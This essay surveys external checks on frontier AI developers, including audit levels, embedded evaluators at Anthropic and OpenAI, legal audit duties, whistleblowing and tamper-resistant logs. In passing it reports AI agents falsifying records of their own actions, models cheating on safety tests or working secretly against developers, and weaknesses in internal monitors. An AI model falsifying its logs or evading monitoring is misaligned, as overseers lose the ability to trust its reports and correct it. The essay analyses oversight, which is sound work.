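| Deception case | A government agency | Whatever it can compel | Complaints and court filings | Court orders and penalties | False statements |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Whatever the job involves | What the law protects | Depends on who receives the report | Omissions, convenient rewrites |
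| Tamper-resistant log | Usually the organisation | Every action the software records | Nothing, unless someone gets access | Nothing automatic | Broken rules |

The private arrangements usually give the checker a closer look, while officials can do more about what they find.

### Did the company follow its own rules?

Homewood and colleagues argue for outside compliance reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and note that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning them. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a safety framework is good enough to manage the risks.

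A reviewer rarely has time to check every record, so the result depends on the sample. Suppose a framework requires written approval for every change to a safeguard, and 5 percent of changes have none. A reviewer who checks 60 changes at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 percent of changes lack approval, that chance falls to 45 percent, and the reviewer would need to check about 300 changes to raise it to 95 percent again. The same calculation works for facial recognition searches. In both cases the sample has to come from a complete list, which the organisation under review usually supplies.

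Reviews can also give false comfort. After a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its privacy promises, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. It hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and gained the power to approve or remove the assessor, who must no longer rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

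### How much does an audit rule out?

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 auditing the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Only at level 4 can auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

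A level 1 audit can show that a company's description matches the evidence it provided, but a dishonest company could provide misleading evidence. Incomplete evidence is a more ordinary problem, as METR found with OpenAI's first batch of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An auditor who confirmed that a test environment was isolated would state which software and network settings the finding covered. If the developer changed any of them, it could no longer cite the audit as proof of isolation. This rule would make it harder for a developer to repeat an old assurance after its staff had seen the safeguard fail.

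Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for such audits. They admit that the two strongest levels are out of reach, which makes the proposal more credible because it limits what their own organisations can promise.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator can't learn about those procedures by sending questions to the finished model.

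*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like that of its own risk staff. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Finding them with so little effort suggests that some weaknesses were easy to find.

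Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models behave as intended throughout training. They also recommend terms that would make an assessment hard to manipulate:

- The developer grants any access the evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them.
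- The assessment runs continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- The evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and control its wording.
- The developer can remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators say whether the removals matter to their conclusions.
- The developer publishes a response that lists which recommendations it will adopt, and serious unresolved concerns go to its board.

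Continuous access would help evaluators detect when a company rewrites its safeguard policy for its own convenience. An evaluator present when staff debated a threshold could see whether the test results or the release date came up first.

### What METR can do at Anthropic

Anthropic has accepted some of these terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them.

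Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

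These terms are much better than those METR had a year earlier, when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain one of its open models to be dangerous. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval, and that OpenAI had given it guidelines on which recommendations were in scope.

No public report has clearly tested the October terms yet. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating came out three weeks after the announcement, but METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. That right is far broader than the one Anthropic described in October. The work had begun in August, so the older terms may have carried over. METR's next report should show whether the October categories are as narrow in practice as they sound.

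Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish, so a reader who hears that "independent evaluators" approved something at Anthropic needs to know which ones.

### What OpenAI's four assessors agreed to

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot OpenAI announced in November was much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

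| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring, agreed only provisionally | Versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, subject to redactions and delays |
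| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, covering only released models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with Goodfire's own analysis software | Lessons as the work proceeds |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the limits of its access, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

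Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one cheated on its safety tests. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. The committee seems to have some influence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, cites trial testimony that the committee twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no resistance, but says there is little information about when or why it did so.

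Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But if an employee had told Apollo about the June 2026 security alert that led to no pause in testing, Apollo could have published this only if OpenAI had confirmed it or Apollo had found other evidence, such as the alert itself. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

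Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain limits on an assessment as essential to the agreement with OpenAI. Readers still won't know what OpenAI withheld, but they can avoid mistaking a restricted assessment for a full one.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He welcomes the pilot and all four assessors, but argues that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's claim that they are a way of meeting the White House accord is plausible, since the accord asks for an external auditor or evaluator but does not require employee-level access.

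### Checks that the law requires

Some laws now require companies to have an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". California removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

Under the Illinois law, the developer still hires the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one unless regulators or professional standards prevent this. The audit also concerns compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company's framework explains its approach to catastrophic risk without deciding whether the approach would work. But an annual audit does give companies a strong reason to keep the kind of records that New York's police auditors often found missing.

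The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's invitation, using powers to enforce the EU AI Act that it has had since 2 August 2026. It can do so if the documents it demands from the developer are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through the developer's software interface or to the source code.

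The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

The Commission's weakness is its limited powers, which were designed mainly for models that companies place on the European market. The worst failures of 2026 happened during internal tests, which the Act's research exemption may cover. The Commission also has to hire people who can evaluate the strongest models, and many of them work for the developers.

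### When a false description is illegal

In the United States, the FTC can take action against a company that deceives its customers. Under its long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so deception is easier to prove than fraud, but it still has to show that customers would care about the particular safeguard.

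The FTC can subpoena documents and require people to testify. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it confirmed in September 2026, could therefore test claims that no assessor has permission to examine. For example, the FTC could compare when staff learned that a safeguard had failed with when the company publicly praised it.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It usually obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it, as it did with Facebook. The order itself can be valuable because it can require outside assessments for many years.

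The FTC regulates businesses, so it can pursue a company that sells surveillance technology but not the police department that uses it. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of only about 100,000 people. Departments that repeat a manufacturer's claims in their own policies would benefit from more cases like this.

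### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a failure long before any auditor arrives. They may be the only people who can explain why an organisation changed a rule, since the reasons may never be written down.

SB 53 protects employees who report that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices that the monitors are off might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could protect the engineer, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and breaking a safety promise is often legal.

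Contracts can silence people even where the law protects them. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the terms. An outside reviewer could easily check for such clauses by reading the contracts.

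Police officers can take serious risks when they contradict their department's account of itself. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors pressing colleagues to play down reports of crime. In October 2009, after he complained, police took him from his home to a hospital, where he spent six days in a psychiatric ward. An internal police investigation later supported much of what he said about the crime reports, and the city settled his lawsuit for $600,000. Without the recordings, it would have been his word against his supervisors'.

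Someone with access to the records still has to check a whistleblower's account, because employees can have a grievance or misunderstand what they see.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Good records make every other form of checking easier, but organisations usually control their own records and could alter them. A tamper-resistant log reduces this problem by making later changes visible.

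Software gives each entry in the log a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 500 of 10,000, its code and every later code change. The organisation could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it also has to send the latest code to an outsider, perhaps once a day. The outsider can't read the entries from the code, but if an auditor later recalculates the codes and the result doesn't match what the outsider received, someone has changed the log.

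Similar methods already protect web browsing. Since 2018, Google Chrome has required new website security certificates to appear in public, tamper-resistant logs. These logs help website owners notice if someone has obtained a false certificate in their name.

A police department could log each facial recognition search in this way, along with every edit to the photo and the supervisor's approval. An inspector general could then pick searches at random and know that nobody had added the approvals afterwards. AI developers would need to keep the logs where the AI agents they record can't tamper with them, since METR found evidence that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions.

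These logs can't show that an entry was true when someone made it, and they can't record a search that an officer asks a friend in another department to run.

### Checking one promise in several ways

Anthropic has declared that its threshold for automated AI research has been met, so its promise to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour should now apply.

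A compliance reviewer would first check whether Anthropic has an internal definition of "critical". If it didn't, the reviewer could report that nobody can tell whether the company is keeping its promise. If it did, the reviewer could take a random sample from the list of critical projects and look for their logs. This would detect poor record keeping, but not a project that Anthropic had left off the list. Anthropic's weapons filters failed in much the same way when contractors' chats bypassed them and nobody noticed.

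An embedded evaluator could look for missing projects by comparing the logs with records of computing use. If development work used 100,000 hours of chip time in a week and the logs accounted for 92,000, someone would have to explain the other 8,000. The evaluator could also test the monitoring by having an agent do something suspicious but harmless 20 times. If the monitors flagged only 15 of the attempts, Anthropic would technically be keeping its promise while missing a quarter of them.

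Anthropic keeps its California compliance documents separate from the voluntary policy that contains this promise. If it did the same in Illinois, an auditor under the Illinois law could approve its compliance without examining the logs.

The European Commission could demand documents about the logging if the logging affected a duty under the AI Act. Its power to evaluate a model would help much less, because testing Claude can't show how Anthropic records its own research.

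The FTC would need a public statement to bring a case. If Anthropic announced that it logged all critical work while managers knew that some teams did not, the FTC could compare the announcement with the managers' emails. It would then have to show that customers were likely to care. If Anthropic said only that it was "strengthening" its logs, the FTC would have a much weaker case.

An engineer whose team had switched off logging to save time could report the breach in one message. The engineer could also report that managers had narrowed the definition of "critical" the week before a deadline, which a reviewer checking only the current definition would miss. If an outsider held the daily codes, Anthropic could not remove an embarrassing entry undetected, but the codes would not reveal work that was never logged.

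### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object that outside checkers would expose valuable secrets. In late November 2026 a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason is a good argument against publishing the report but a weaker one against showing it to the committee in confidence, unless Anthropic expects a leak.

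Technical methods may reduce the conflict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on letting outsiders run confidential tests on a company's model. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in one such project Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which would stop a developer from training its model to pass. But the collaboration published only its method, with no score for the model it used, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of test data. Both experiments are encouraging, but they are far from an audit of a whole company.

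Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, and it increased its security spending afterwards.

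METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators in the developer's offices can work on the developer's secure machines instead of taking files away. Because these evaluators may overhear more than they need to, the paper also suggests supervision, vetting and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor.

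Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included around fifteen interviews. Six people from Apollo Research will spend a combined two years at OpenAI. Even at $1 million per person per year, $2 million would be 0.4 percent of the revenue at which a company comes under SB 53. Evaluators also take up the time of the company's own engineers, which could cost more than the evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to limit the demands on engineers' time.

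A shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says verification is valuable but worries that people are "putting the cart before the horse", because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her argument is strongest for claims that a model is safe. An auditor can find out whether monitors were on during a test, or whether a supervisor approved a search, without a mature science of AI risk.

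### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid offending it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges says such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from a financial audit.

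METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and those companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had affected the process, including how hard it resisted redactions.

METR's defenders can point to its finances and conduct. It takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't resolve, though companies give it free use of their models. In November it publicly disputed the wording of Anthropic's claim about the pace of its research, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its host probably wouldn't have done.

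Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a public body that could set standards for auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But federal law gives examiners of national banks the power to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can't send them away after a critical report. METR works at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement, and Anthropic's staff have no legal duty to answer its questions.
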